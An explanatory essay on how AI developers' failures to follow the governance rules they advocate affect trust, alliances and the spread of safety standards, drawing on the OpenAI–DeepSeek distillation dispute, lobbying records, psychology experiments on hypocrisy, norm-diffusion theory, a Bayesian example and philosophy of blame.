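# When AI developers advocate rules they have not followed: effects on trust, alliances and safety standards

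## What counts as inconsistency between a developer's norms and its conduct?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also try to influence the rules for building them. Their executives testify to legislatures, publish principles, sign pledges and lobby officials, and they ask rivals to accept limits on how developers collect data, test models and schedule releases. These companies have often departed from the rules they recommend. How much that matters depends partly on the kind of departure.

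In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a new chatbot model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had built it with OpenAI data obtained without authorisation. OpenAI said that Chinese companies were constantly trying to distil leading American models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. *Scraping for Me, Not for Thee* (Sherman, 2025), published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, points out that OpenAI had trained its own models partly on huge amounts of material scraped from the web, typically without the permission of the people who held it. Sherman called this hypocrisy, but granted that the facts about DeepSeek were still uncertain and that theft of American companies' intellectual property is a real problem.

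A public norm is a rule of conduct that a developer publicly says developers ought to follow. Inconsistency is a mismatch between a developer's public norm and its conduct. The definition leaves out motive because outsiders can often establish a mismatch from the record but can seldom establish the reason for it. Perceived hypocrisy is an observer's judgement that the mismatch shows the developer has claimed virtue it has not earned. A company can therefore be inconsistent for years without anybody noticing, and observers can see hypocrisy in a company whose conduct matches its public norms. In the DeepSeek case, the scraping is conduct, and "hypocrisy" is Sherman's judgement of it.

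Whether a company's conduct is inconsistent also depends heavily on how it worded its norm. A developer that asks for a law requiring every developer to delay risky releases, but meanwhile continues to make them, has not clearly broken its own rule, since a person can favour a higher tax without voluntarily paying extra. The company may sincerely think restraint is worthwhile only if everyone joins. The charge of inconsistency is stronger if the company has said that developers should already behave this way, or has presented itself as doing so.

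### Three beliefs behind credibility

Governance credibility is the degree to which others believe a developer's statements about rules and rely on them when making or joining rules. It depends on their believing that the developer is sincere, is competent and will keep its word. This division draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, which argues that people deciding whether to trust someone look for evidence of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation, usually in relation to a particular claim or commitment. Her example is a car accident in which one driver makes a claim about how the damage happened and another promises to pay for it. The claim is already true or false, but whether the promise is kept depends on what the driver does later.

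AI developers issue both warnings and promises. When a company warns that its next model could help someone build a biological weapon, a legislator has to ask whether the company means it and whether its staff can measure such a risk. If the company promises to hold the model back until it has safeguards, the legislator also has to ask whether it will keep that promise after a rival launches a model. An inconsistency may damage trust on some of these points more than on others. A history of scraping has little bearing on whether OpenAI's engineers can test a model for dangerous abilities, but it may well make listeners doubt that the company is sincere when it talks about authorisation.

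A company's credibility is what others believe about it, so it can be higher or lower than the company deserves. O'Neill complained that public debate focuses on who is trusted and neglects the harder question of who is trustworthy. Polls measure general attitudes to types of people. In a 2007 British survey, 90% of respondents said they trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. These figures do not show whether a patient should believe a particular doctor. For the same reason, a poll on trust in "AI companies" is weak evidence about whether a regulator relies on one company's promise.

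O'Neill added that untrustworthy speakers have to hide their untrustworthiness. This makes assurances hard to interpret when they are easy to give. A voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law obliges a company to keep, is easy to make. A costly signal is evidence of sincerity because an insincere actor would have to give up too much to copy it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a possible example: in November 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. How strong a signal this unilateral restraint is depends on what the company gives up by waiting and whether a less sincere company would have had its own reasons to wait.

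Outsiders can also gather evidence directly. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside a developer, can see conduct that a press release leaves out. O'Neill's warning about auditors applies here too: an inspection may improve behaviour without increasing public trust if nobody outside can understand the results.

### Five kinds of inconsistency

The mismatch between norm and conduct takes five main forms, and one episode can fall under more than one of them.

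1. Past conduct breaks the rule that the developer now urges. OpenAI had collected training data without permission before it objected that a rival might have done the same.
2. The developer applies a rule only to others. OpenAI continued to defend its own scraping while it spoke of working with the US government to protect its models from copying.
3. The developer supports a rule in public and opposes it in private. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress in May 2023 for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems; a month later Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported that the company had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act.
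4. The developer breaks a promise. A company would do this if it pledged to publish safety results with every major model and then released one without them.
5. The developer revises a promise before it binds. A company would do this if it promised to stop training at a certain level of danger and then raised the level as its models approached it.

Private opposition is the hardest of these to establish. Perrigo relied on documents that the European Commission released under freedom of information rules. The documents concerned changes that would have reduced the regulatory burden on OpenAI. A company can want strict regulation and still think a particular clause is badly drafted, so a critic who alleges inconsistency has to show that the clause contained what the company had praised in public.

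A developer's proposal can match its published positions and still fall short of what people expect from its reputation, so whether it seems inconsistent can depend on the comparison chosen. This happened with a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and that leaked in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with the company's reputation and with the FRONTIER Act, a stricter bill already in the House of Representatives, and found it much weaker. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, compared it with a policy framework the company had advocated for months. He said the draft merely put published ideas into legislative language, according to a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Mowshowitz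 (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than no bill at all, because it would have preempted (displaced) so much state law.

Broken promises seem simpler to identify, since there is a text to check. Many of the relevant promises are in a developer's safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. But a company can formally adopt a policy without changing its daily practice, which organisational researchers call decoupling. For example, staff may fill in the required forms while the release still goes ahead on the date the sales department wanted. This can happen without any sentence in the policy being false, and outsiders may not find out.

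Revision is a separate case because the company never breaks the original promise. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a public archive of safety goals that the company has completed or "meaningfully modified". One archived goal called for an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards by 1 January 2027, and Anthropic recorded it as complete early, on 6 October 2026. If Anthropic had instead loosened the goal that October, it would not have missed a deadline or breached the promise, but anyone who had relied on the original goal would have had a fair complaint. A company gives less cause for complaint if it openly reserves the right to revise, though this also makes its promise less valuable from the start.

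A developer that has honestly changed its mind can also look inconsistent, because its past conduct conflicts with the rule it now supports. *Business and human rights* (2013) describes corporations that moved from violating human rights norms to committing themselves to those norms and even encouraging others to follow them. Outside pressure on these firms was growing at the time, so their new role does not prove that their convictions changed. A company's later conduct is better evidence. One would expect a company that has honestly changed its mind to admit its earlier practice, explain what it has learned since, and apply the new rule to itself even where that costs money. Timing also matters. A company's claim to have learned that copying is wrong is less persuasive if it comes just after the company has built its own product by copying.

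### How norms emerge and spread

Research on how rules of conduct become accepted helps explain why a speaker's record should matter to whether a rule succeeds. The standard account comes from international relations. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and describes a norm's life cycle in three stages.

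In the first stage, emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others to adopt a new standard of behaviour. If they persuade a critical mass, the norm passes a tipping point, though many new norms never do. A cascade then begins, in which adopters press the rest to follow, and states join for legitimacy, conformity and esteem, often without a domestic campaign. In the last stage, internalisation, people comply out of habit and professional training and rarely debate the norm. Women's suffrage followed this course. Twenty countries had adopted it by 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years.

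Persuasion matters most while a norm is emerging because the other sources of pressure do not exist yet. There is no majority to follow and usually no treaty or agency to define a violation, and campaigners rarely have the power to coerce a strong government. They have to convince people that a practice is wrong when it looks normal and existing norms support it. A listener who doubts the campaigner at this stage has few other reasons to go along, whereas someone who joins later, once the norm is spreading, can follow the majority regardless of who first proposed it. If this account carries over to companies, inconsistency should do the most harm while a rule is new. Some of the AI proposals are at a very early stage. Cimino wrote that Anthropic was still working out whether its ideas on pacing development could become policy language.

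It is uncertain whether Finnemore and Sikkink's theory applies to AI developers. They generalised from cases about states and offered their threshold, about a third of all states, as a tentative hypothesis. With only a few leading AI developers, a third might mean one or two companies. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) still listed norm entrepreneurship in AI as a subject for future research, and suggested that the theory might need refining to cover sources of norms such as networks of programmers.

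Finnemore and Sikkink explain norm entrepreneurs largely by empathy, altruism and belief in an ideal. Their examples include the suffragettes, who went on hunger strike, and Henry Dunant, the Swiss banker who helped found the Red Cross after witnessing the battle of Solferino in 1859. Dunant asked armies to spare the wounded but commanded no army himself. An AI developer is an unusual norm entrepreneur because it sells products in the industry it asks governments to regulate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation and then listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them.

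Hurel and Lobato's *Unpacking Cyber Norms* explains that companies promoting norms usually change their own practice first and offer it for imitation, while campaigning groups try to change how states behave. Microsoft, the paper's case study, did some of both. In 2017 it called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" to restrain governments' cyberattacks, and sceptics replied that insecure software was part of the problem. A developer that urges a rule without first adopting it cannot persuade by example, as companies usually do, and it also lacks the disinterested standing of a campaigner such as Henry Dunant, co-founder of the Red Cross.

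When a developer advocates a rule that would bind it, its knowledge of training large models helps it seem competent, since few outsiders know as much. But it also seems less sincere, because listeners have reason to fear regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its leading firms, instead of the public. The developer's own participation is also unusually important. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm would fail in its purpose without that state. For this reason, the support of France and Britain, which both produced land mines, counted for more in the campaign to ban the weapon than the support of a country that neither made nor used them. Leading AI developers resemble these producers. Campaigners also commonly point to gaps between what their targets say and what they do, and rivals and critics can do the same to a developer as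 soon as it starts to campaign.

A developer that advocates rules it has not followed may lose the trust of officials, rivals and the public. Safety advocates, legislators and other companies may also stop working with it. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as on the defensive after its draft bill leaked. The inconsistency could also slow the adoption of safety standards, but this need not happen even if trust and alliances suffer. The ban on land mines spread even though the United States refused to join the treaty. American officials nonetheless felt obliged to explain why they still needed mines in South Korea, which Finnemore and Sikkink take as evidence that even a government breaking the norm had recognised it.

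## Why does failing to follow one's own advice cost trust?

When a company calls for a rule, listeners also draw conclusions about the company. If an executive says it is reckless to release an untested model, most people will assume that the executive's own company tests its models. They may feel misled if they find out it does not, even if the executive never mentioned the company's practice.

Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal. Condemning a behaviour suggests that one does not engage in it, so hypocrites gain a reputation they have not earned. People might instead dislike hypocrites for being inconsistent, lacking self-control, or doing what they know to be wrong. The researchers ran five studies to test their account.

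### Hypocrisy as a false signal

In the first study, 619 participants read four scenarios about possible misconduct, such as cheating in a take-home chemistry exam, and rated how trustworthy and likeable a character was. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, characters who condemned the misconduct got better ratings only when participants had no information about the characters' own behavior. In the second study, condemning misconduct improved a character's reputation more than directly denying it. If this carries over to AI, a company that says all developers ought to test for dangerous abilities may gain more trust than one that merely says it runs such tests, and so have more trust to lose.

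The third study compared hypocrites with liars. Its 451 participants read about people who did something wrong, such as downloading music illegally, after condemning it, falsely denying that they did it, or saying nothing. Participants rated the liars well below the people who had said nothing (*d* = 0.57) and the hypocrites slightly below the liars (*d* = 0.26). Here *d* is the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The ranking of hypocrites below liars is the least secure of these results. A replication with 338 participants found a gap of only 0.08, which could easily be due to chance, but it had too few participants to detect a small difference reliably.

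The fourth study is the best evidence for false signalling. It included "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behaviour but admitted that they sometimes engaged in it. Participants thought no worse of them than of people who did the same thing without judging anyone. Honest hypocrites still acted against their stated values, so if inconsistency alone caused the dislike, the admission should not have helped so much. In the fifth study, confessing to an unrelated but equally serious wrong did not help hypocrites in this way, so confession seems to help only when it corrects the false impression.

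By this account, a developer that calls for mandatory safety testing and admits that its own tests fall short should lose less trust than one that lets people assume its tests are adequate. However, the scenarios involved private individuals and everyday misconduct, and nobody in them was asking for a law.

People may also be partly right to distrust hypocrites. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (2025) reports that people who blame others for what they do themselves tend to be less motivated to benefit others. This association cannot show what any particular hypocrite intends.

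### When inconsistency looks like hypocrisy

People often forgive inconsistency, and sometimes they even prefer it. Overweight patients, for example, would rather take health advice from doctors who rarely exercise than from those who exercise a lot, perhaps because they expect less judgement. *From inconsistency to hypocrisy* (Effron, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018) reviews such findings to explain when inconsistency provokes condemnation. It argues that observers condemn a speaker only when they notice a mismatch between words and deeds and interpret it as claiming an undeserved moral benefit, such as looking virtuous, being trusted or having the standing to tell others what to do.

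Observers can disagree about whether someone's conduct contradicts their advice. William Bennett, a former American education secretary who edited *The Book of Virtues*, gambled away $1.4 million in two months. His critics thought this contradicted his preaching about virtue, while his defenders pointed out that he had never preached against gambling. Observers also seem to watch a speaker more closely when the speaker claims to care about them. In one study, graduate students imagined a thesis adviser who did or did not help them. Whether she helped had much more effect on how consistent she seemed if she had first claimed to have her students' interests at heart. A developer that says it works for the benefit of humanity may face similar scrutiny.

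Once people have noticed a mismatch between words and deeds, the order of the two affects how they explain it. Participants in another study judged a student more hypocritical for promoting safe sex and then failing to practise it than for failing first and promoting it later, because in the second case they inferred that the student had learned a lesson. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) found the same pattern for companies, as Effron and colleagues report: a company seemed more hypocritical if it broke a social responsibility policy it already had than if it adopted the policy after the offending conduct. A company that adopted the policy later could still seem hypocritical, though. OpenAI scraped the web before it complained that DeepSeek might have copied its models, which is the more forgivable order, but it went on defending its scraping, so observers had little reason to infer that it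 had changed its mind.

The reasons given for a position also matter. Participants in one experiment read about a politician who first opposed gay marriage and later supported it. They judged the change more hypocritical when the original reason was tradition, a moral reason, than when it was the cost of changing government systems. Even participants who approved of the new position judged it this way. A developer that calls a safety rule a moral duty therefore probably risks more by dropping it than one that presents the same rule as prudent engineering.

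A reputation for virtue can protect a speaker if the misconduct is ambiguous. In one experiment, participants judged a white executive who had promoted only white employees. When the executive said that the rejected black candidates had performed worst, participants were more lenient if the executive had previously championed racial equality. But when the executive privately admitted to thinking black people unsuitable for management, the same advocacy made the executive seem more hypocritical and drew harsher condemnation. Many disputes in AI involve ambiguous conduct, such as a rushed test that may or may not have been adequate. A company with a good reputation for safety may get the benefit of the doubt several times, then lose more trust than its rivals would when somebody documents a clear breach.

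Observers' own interests also influence their judgement. Supporters tend to excuse a politician whose statement contradicts an earlier action, while opponents call it hypocrisy. But when the politician makes the statement first and then acts against it, supporters are no more forgiving than opponents. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* proposes the stronger hypothesis that people mostly point out hypocrisy when they want to dismiss a message that threatens them. A rival that would lose money under a proposed AI rule has an obvious motive to dwell on its sponsor's record. The charge may still be true, but the number of people making it is poor evidence of how much trust the sponsor has lost among undecided listeners.

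Most of these experiments used Western participants. Effron and colleagues describe a study in which Americans, Japanese and Indonesians all condemned a misdeed more harshly if the wrongdoer had preached against it, but the increase was larger among the Americans. A developer that doesn't follow its own advice may therefore lose less trust in Japan or Indonesia than in the United States.

### Effects on the advice itself

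A listener can think badly of an advocate and still accept the advice. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber measured both reactions in research on climate scientists. They began with two large online surveys about a researcher who advised people to use less energy (Indiana University, *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible*, 2016). On a scale from −1 to +1, the researcher's credibility averaged 0.00 when the researcher used a lot of energy at home and +0.55 when the researcher used little.

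Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, then asked whether the damage extended to support for public policies. They recruited 3,646 Americans online, and each read a randomly assigned account of a talk by a distinguished climate researcher. The researcher recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. Answering an audience question, he described his home as either modest and efficient or large with a high energy bill. His credibility averaged +0.51 with the modest home and +0.07 with the large one. Support for the recommended policy fell much less, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the drop was only 0.07 points and could have been due to chance.

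Credibility fell by 22% of its scale's full range, and policy support fell by about 5% of its own. The comparison is rough, partly because one of the six credibility questions asked whether the researcher's behaviour matched his advice, so some of the fall just shows that participants had noticed the inconsistency. Even so, the results suggest that inconsistency can badly damage an advocate's credibility while reducing support for the rule much less.

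Small changes in public support may not affect legislation much. Attari and colleagues acknowledge that they measured survey opinions, and they cite research finding that legislators respond far more to organised activists than to public opinion. They did not test how long the effects last. In a separate experiment with 1,772 participants, researchers who had cut their energy use regained most of their credibility, so the loss need not be permanent.

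Inconsistency seems to hurt experts more than ordinary people. In *Credibility, communication, and climate change* (Sparkman and Attari, 2020), 2,362 participants read about a woman who recommended a renewable energy plan. She was either a leading scientist or a neighbour, and she lived very sustainably, fairly sustainably or unsustainably. On a scale from −1 to +1, the scientist's credibility was 0.56 when she lived fairly sustainably and 0.18 when she lived unsustainably (*d* = 1.07). The neighbour's fell from 0.59 to 0.31 (*d* = 0.88). The gap between the two roles was wider for interest in the energy plan, which dropped from 3.08 to 2.57 on a five-point scale when the scientist lived unsustainably, but only from 3.05 to 2.87 when the neighbour did.

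The very sustainable advocate, who ate no meat or cheese and never flew, was no more credible than the one who had only cut back. Sparkman and Attari suspect that listeners resent people who make them feel inadequate. If the same is true of companies, a developer that follows its own rule reasonably well may gain about as much trust as one that goes far beyond it, at least with the general public. A regulator checking a specific commitment would probably be stricter.

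### Following the rule as a costly signal

The studies of climate scientists mainly measured the penalty for inconsistency, while research on solar panels looked more closely at why consistent advocates persuade people. In *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*, Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues start with the example of an unfamiliar mushroom. Someone who says it is safe may be lying or mistaken, but someone who eats it almost certainly believes it is safe. Eating it is a costly signal of belief, because anyone who thought the mushroom poisonous would expect to be harmed.

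They applied the idea to a campaign that ran in 56 Connecticut towns between 2012 and 2015. Each town had a volunteer "ambassador" who encouraged residents to install solar panels, and about a third of the ambassadors installed panels through the programme themselves. The near-final draft of the study reports that these ambassadors recruited 38% more residents than the others did. After adjusting for the type and timing of the campaign, the researchers estimated the difference at about 19 installations per town.

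Ambassadors who installed panels might also have been keener or better informed, which could explain their success. The researchers therefore used only the variation in installation that came from whether an ambassador's roof was suitable for panels, since a roof's structure and shade should have little to do with the ambassador's enthusiasm. They estimated an effect of about 27 installations per town, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 10 to 45. The estimate is imprecise, and it assumes that an ambassador's roof affected recruitment only through whether the ambassador installed panels.

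Online experiments gave similar results. In the first, 200 participants rated on a seven-point scale how likely they would be to install panels. The average rating was 5.06 if the ambassador had installed panels and 3.97 if not (*d* = 0.75). A later experiment with 1,206 participants covered four unusual behaviours, including buying only used goods and replacing a lawn with more sustainable ground cover. The effect was smaller (*d* = 0.33).

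The second experiment, with 399 participants, separated the ambassador's conduct from their beliefs. Participants imagined overhearing the ambassador say in confidence that solar power was or was not beneficial. They were more inclined to follow an ambassador who had not installed panels but privately believed in them (average rating 4.89) than one who had installed them but privately thought them useless (2.46, *d* = 1.54). Once participants knew what the ambassador thought, whether the ambassador had installed panels had only a small effect (*d* = 0.25).

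This result limits how far dislike of hypocrites can explain a loss of influence. Jordan and colleagues showed that people think badly of someone who sends a false moral signal. Kraft-Todd and colleagues found that people deciding whether to take advice mostly want to know whether the adviser believes it, and that they judge this by conduct when they have no better evidence. For AI developers, a leaked internal memo could therefore matter more than a public breach. If the memo showed that executives privately worried about a danger they had described in public, people might still believe their warning despite the company's failure to act on it, but trust in their promises to act would be harder to restore.

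Campaigners for solar panels, like advocates of the proposed AI rules, could not tell people that everybody else was already taking part, because only 0.3% of American households had panels. In Finnemore and Sikkink's account of how norms spread, persuasion matters most before many others have joined. But residents who see an ambassador's panels also learn that they might benefit personally from buying their own. A legislator who sees a developer delay a model learns that the developer takes a risk seriously, and may learn little about whether a law would work.

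### From individuals to companies and governments

Effron and colleagues report that people often treat organisations as if they were individuals, and that both employees and outsiders react badly when an organisation departs from its stated values. Their most useful corporate example compares firms that had backdated stock options, a breach of good corporate governance. Share prices fell further at firms that had previously launched social responsibility initiatives on governance than at firms whose initiatives concerned something else. Both groups had presented themselves as responsible and committed the same offence, so the comparison comes fairly close to isolating the effect of inconsistency. But the firms chose their own initiatives, so they may have differed in other ways.

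Companies can also benefit from promises they do not keep. In another study that Effron and colleagues cite, shareholders rewarded companies for announcing governance reforms whether or not the companies carried them out. Announcing reforms without carrying them out is most likely to work when outsiders cannot see what a company does, as is often the case in AI development.

A company can be inconsistent for innocent reasons that do not apply to an individual. Its marketing department may praise an environmental policy without knowing what its factories emit, and an AI developer's lobbyists and safety researchers may sincerely want different laws. Observers may not accept such explanations. Dong and colleagues (2021) found that people saw a competent person's inconsistency as more intentional and self-interested than an incompetent person's, and condemned it more severely. They did so even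 when the competence was unrelated to the misconduct. Leading AI developers are known for technical skill, so they may struggle to persuade people that a lapse was an oversight.

None of these experiments asked participants to judge an AI developer. The effects are probably in the same direction for AI companies, given the evidence on other firms, but their sizes are much less certain. Most participants were members of the public who read a few paragraphs about a stranger. A senator or a rival's chief executive has dealt with the company before, has staff to check its claims and may need its cooperation whatever its record.

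Britain's experience during the Covid-19 pandemic suggests that one prominent person's conduct can damage trust in a whole institution. In May 2020 newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, a government adviser, had left London during lockdown and gone with his family to Durham, 270 miles away. *The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020) used more than 220,000 survey results collected between 24 April and 11 June, according to Civil Service World's *Public confidence in government's handling of coronavirus shattered by Dominic Cummings effect*. Confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic fell in England after the news, but there was no similar fall in Scotland or Wales. The researchers concluded that the adviser's conduct was the likely cause. Adherence to the restrictions, which had already been declining gradually, declined faster in the following weeks.

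People were not randomly assigned to hear the news, so any other change confined to England at about the same time could have contributed. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2020) noted that trust was already lower in England and thought the episode might have been a "last straw". They also suggested that the lack of sanctions on Cummings had strengthened the impression of one law for the powerful and another for everyone else. The public may therefore have been reacting to the government's decision to keep him as well as to the journey. Cummings had also broken restrictions that the government was imposing on everyone, while an AI developer that ignores its own proposal usually breaks no law. The reaction to the developer would probably be milder, unless it had promised to follow the rule.

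### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how a breach can lower trust even among listeners who feel no moral indignation. Suppose a legislator wonders whether a developer is sincere, meaning that it really thinks a proposed safety rule is worth its cost. The legislator starts with a 50% belief that it is, or odds of 1 to 1. The rule for updating is:

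new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the developer is sincere ÷ probability if it is insincere)

The probabilities below are invented for illustration. The developer first advocates the rule. A sincere developer does this with probability 0.8, and an insincere one with probability 0.6, because advocacy takes little effort and is good for a company's image. The odds become 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or 4 to 3, so the legislator's belief that the developer is sincere rises only to 57%. The legislator then finds out whether the developer follows the rule itself.

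| What the legislator learns next | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Belief in sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer complies at a cost | 0.7 | 0.3 | 76% |
| The developer breaks the rule | 0.3 | 0.7 | 36% |
| The developer breaks the rule, and competition makes this equally likely for both types | 0.7 | 0.7 | 57% |

When a developer breaks a rule it advocated, a legislator trusts it less than before it said anything, because the legislator thinks an insincere developer is more likely to break the rule than a sincere one. If competition would force any company to break the rule, the breach is not evidence about sincerity, and the legislator trusts the developer as much as they did just after it advocated the rule.

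The order of events can matter here for the same reason it did in the experiments. If the breach came years before the advocacy, a developer that is sincere today may have thought differently then. If the probability that a sincere developer had committed an earlier breach were 0.5 rather than 0.3, belief in the developer's sincerity would be 49% instead of 36%.

This calculation leaves out the resentment that Jordan and colleagues found. If the legislator inferred nothing from silence, a developer that broke the rule without advocating it would end up at 30%. That is lower than the hypocrite's 36%, because advocacy still counts slightly in the hypocrite's favour. Participants in their third study instead preferred wrongdoers who had said nothing to hypocrites. They were judging general character, and the silent wrongdoers had not misled anyone. A legislator might similarly be less willing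 to take a hypocritical developer's word than a silent rival's, even after concluding that the hypocrite cares more about safety.

Competition can also make compliance more informative. Suppose the pressure is so strong that even a sincere developer breaks the rule with probability 0.95, and an insincere one with probability 0.99. A breach then lowers an observer's belief that the developer is sincere only from 57% to 56%. But a sincere developer is five times as likely as an insincere one to comply, so compliance raises that belief to 87%. Unilateral restraint, such as Anthropic's pause in November 2026, could therefore be strong evidence of sincerity when few companies hold back, provided that an insincere company would have been much less likely to pause.

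## Does the advocate's own breach make the rule less sound?

A legislator who decides that a developer is insincere still has to decide how to vote on the rule it proposed. Critics often treat these as one decision. They point out that the company does what it wants to ban, and conclude that nobody needs to take the ban seriously. Logicians call this argument *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too", and textbooks usually list it as a fallacy.

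### The argument from "you do it too"

Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, sets out the textbook version in steps. Against a developer that wants outside testing before every release, it would run as follows:

1. The developer says that companies should let outsiders test new models before release, because untested models can be dangerous.
2. The developer releases models that no outsider has tested.
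3. Therefore untested models are not dangerous, or companies need not let outsiders test them.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Whether a model can help someone build a weapon depends on the model, not on the developer's release schedule. In Aikin's example, a father who smokes tells his son not to. The father's habit does not make cigarettes safer. To reach the conclusion, the critic would need a further premise, such as that people never break sound rules, which is false.

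One way to check whether an objection concerns the rule is to imagine that somebody else had proposed it. If a consumer group proposed an identical testing bill, the bill would have the same costs and benefits, and the developer's record would be irrelevant. The record does give legislators a reason to read the developer's own draft closely for loopholes, but their objection would then be to any loopholes they found.

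### Sincerity and feasibility

A breach can still matter indirectly. People accept many claims on a speaker's authority because they cannot check them, and an authority is useful only if it says what it believes. If the speaker's conduct suggests that it doesn't believe the claim, listeners lose one reason to accept the claim, though they gain no reason to think it false.

Aikin adds three conditions that make this inference apply much more narrowly than most accusations of hypocrisy do. First, the speaker's circumstances must resemble those the advice was meant for. A father who sends a small child to bed at 7:30 and stays up later himself has no double standard, since adults need less sleep. Second, the breach must be regular, because a vegetarian who once gave in and ate ribs probably still thinks that eating meat is wrong. Third, it must be recent, because people change their minds. By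 these criteria, a developer that skipped one safety test years before it called for mandatory testing has given little evidence of insincerity, while one that skips the tests at every release, including the one just after its testimony, has given a lot.

Developers usually offer arguments as well as their authority, and an argument is as good as its evidence, whoever makes it. Aikin responds that people unfamiliar with a subject cannot easily tell a good argument from a bad one, and that an insincere speaker may have picked the evidence selectively. This applies to AI because developers run many of the tests for dangerous abilities themselves. A legislator who has only the developer's word must therefore consider the developer's record, but independent test results would make that record largely irrelevant.

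Criticising insincere advocates may also make other advocates easier to believe. Jeffers and Schaefer, in *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms*, argue that condemning hypocrites makes people's claims about their values more credible, because false claims become risky. Anyone who applies to work for a vegan organisation can claim to be vegan, but if people condemn hypocrites severely enough, the claim is risky for a meat-eater and carries almost no risk for a real vegan. The same pressure could deter AI companies from advocating rules they do not intend to follow. But if critics attack every company that breaks a rule it advocates, whatever the reason, a sincere company may decide it is safer to advocate nothing.

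A breach can also be evidence that the rule is too demanding. Someone who sincerely recommends a plan has a motive to follow it. If they also have the means and still regularly fail, the plan may be unworkable, and nobody is obliged to do the impossible. How far this counts against an AI rule depends on why the developer failed. If a large developer tried and failed to secure its models against theft by foreign intelligence services, smaller companies would probably fail too, and a law requiring them to succeed would be a bad law. But if a developer dropped a safety test because the delay would have lost it customers to a rival, a law that delayed the rival as well would remove the obstacle. If the developer never tried to follow the rule, its failure is almost no evidence about whether the rule is feasible.

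Aikin compares advocates who cannot act alone to passengers in a train robbery. Together they could overpower the robber, but a passenger who rushed him alone would be shot. Someone who urges everybody to attack together is not a hypocrite for staying seated until the others agree. The accused can even turn the charge of hypocrisy to their advantage, which Aikin calls "tu quoque judo". When critics attacked Al Gore for flying around the world to warn about climate change, they drew attention to how few alternatives governments and industry had provided. A developer can similarly argue that its failure to slow down alone shows why a law is needed, but this argument fails if the developer could have complied with little sacrifice.

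### Standing to blame

Developers also accuse one another, as OpenAI did when it said that Chinese companies were copying American models. An accuser can be right about the facts and still lack standing, the right to blame. *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (Fritz and Miller, 2018) gives the example of Jeff and Kate, who both cheat on the American law school entrance test. Jeff then blames Kate for cheating. Kate is guilty, but she can reasonably ask what right Jeff has to blame her.

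R. Jay Wallace explained this in 2010 in terms of the equality of persons. Everybody has an interest in being protected from moral criticism. Hypocrites expose others to it while shielding themselves, and so treat other people's interests as less important than their own. Fritz and Miller agree that equality is the key, but point out that this explanation works best for blame that its target hears, and silent resentment can be hypocritical too. They trace the fault to a disposition to blame others, but not oneself, for breaking the same norm, without any good reason for the difference. Someone with this disposition implicitly denies that moral rules apply equally to everyone. That equality is what gives people the right to blame each other, so the hypocrite forfeits the right by denying it, much as a son who disowns his family gives up his claim to an inheritance. Jeff could recover his standing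 by coming to blame himself as he blames Kate.

Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, offers a simpler test. People have standing to blame if they are committed to the values the act violates, which means endorsing those values and being at least somewhat motivated to act on them. Todd considers a man who abandoned his wife and baby at 25 to travel the world, but who by 45 has become a devoted husband and father. In Todd's view, he may condemn a younger man who does the same, as long as he doesn't pretend that he can't understand why someone would do it. Todd distinguishes this standing from a reputation for good judgement, which takes longer to recover. A film critic who praised a disastrous film does not win back her readers just by admitting the mistake. By the same reasoning, a reformed developer could be entitled to criticise its rivals well before many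 people believed that it had reformed.

Both accounts concern individuals. A company has no feelings of guilt that outsiders can examine, so they have to judge it by its conduct, such as whether it describes its own breaches as plainly as it describes a rival's.

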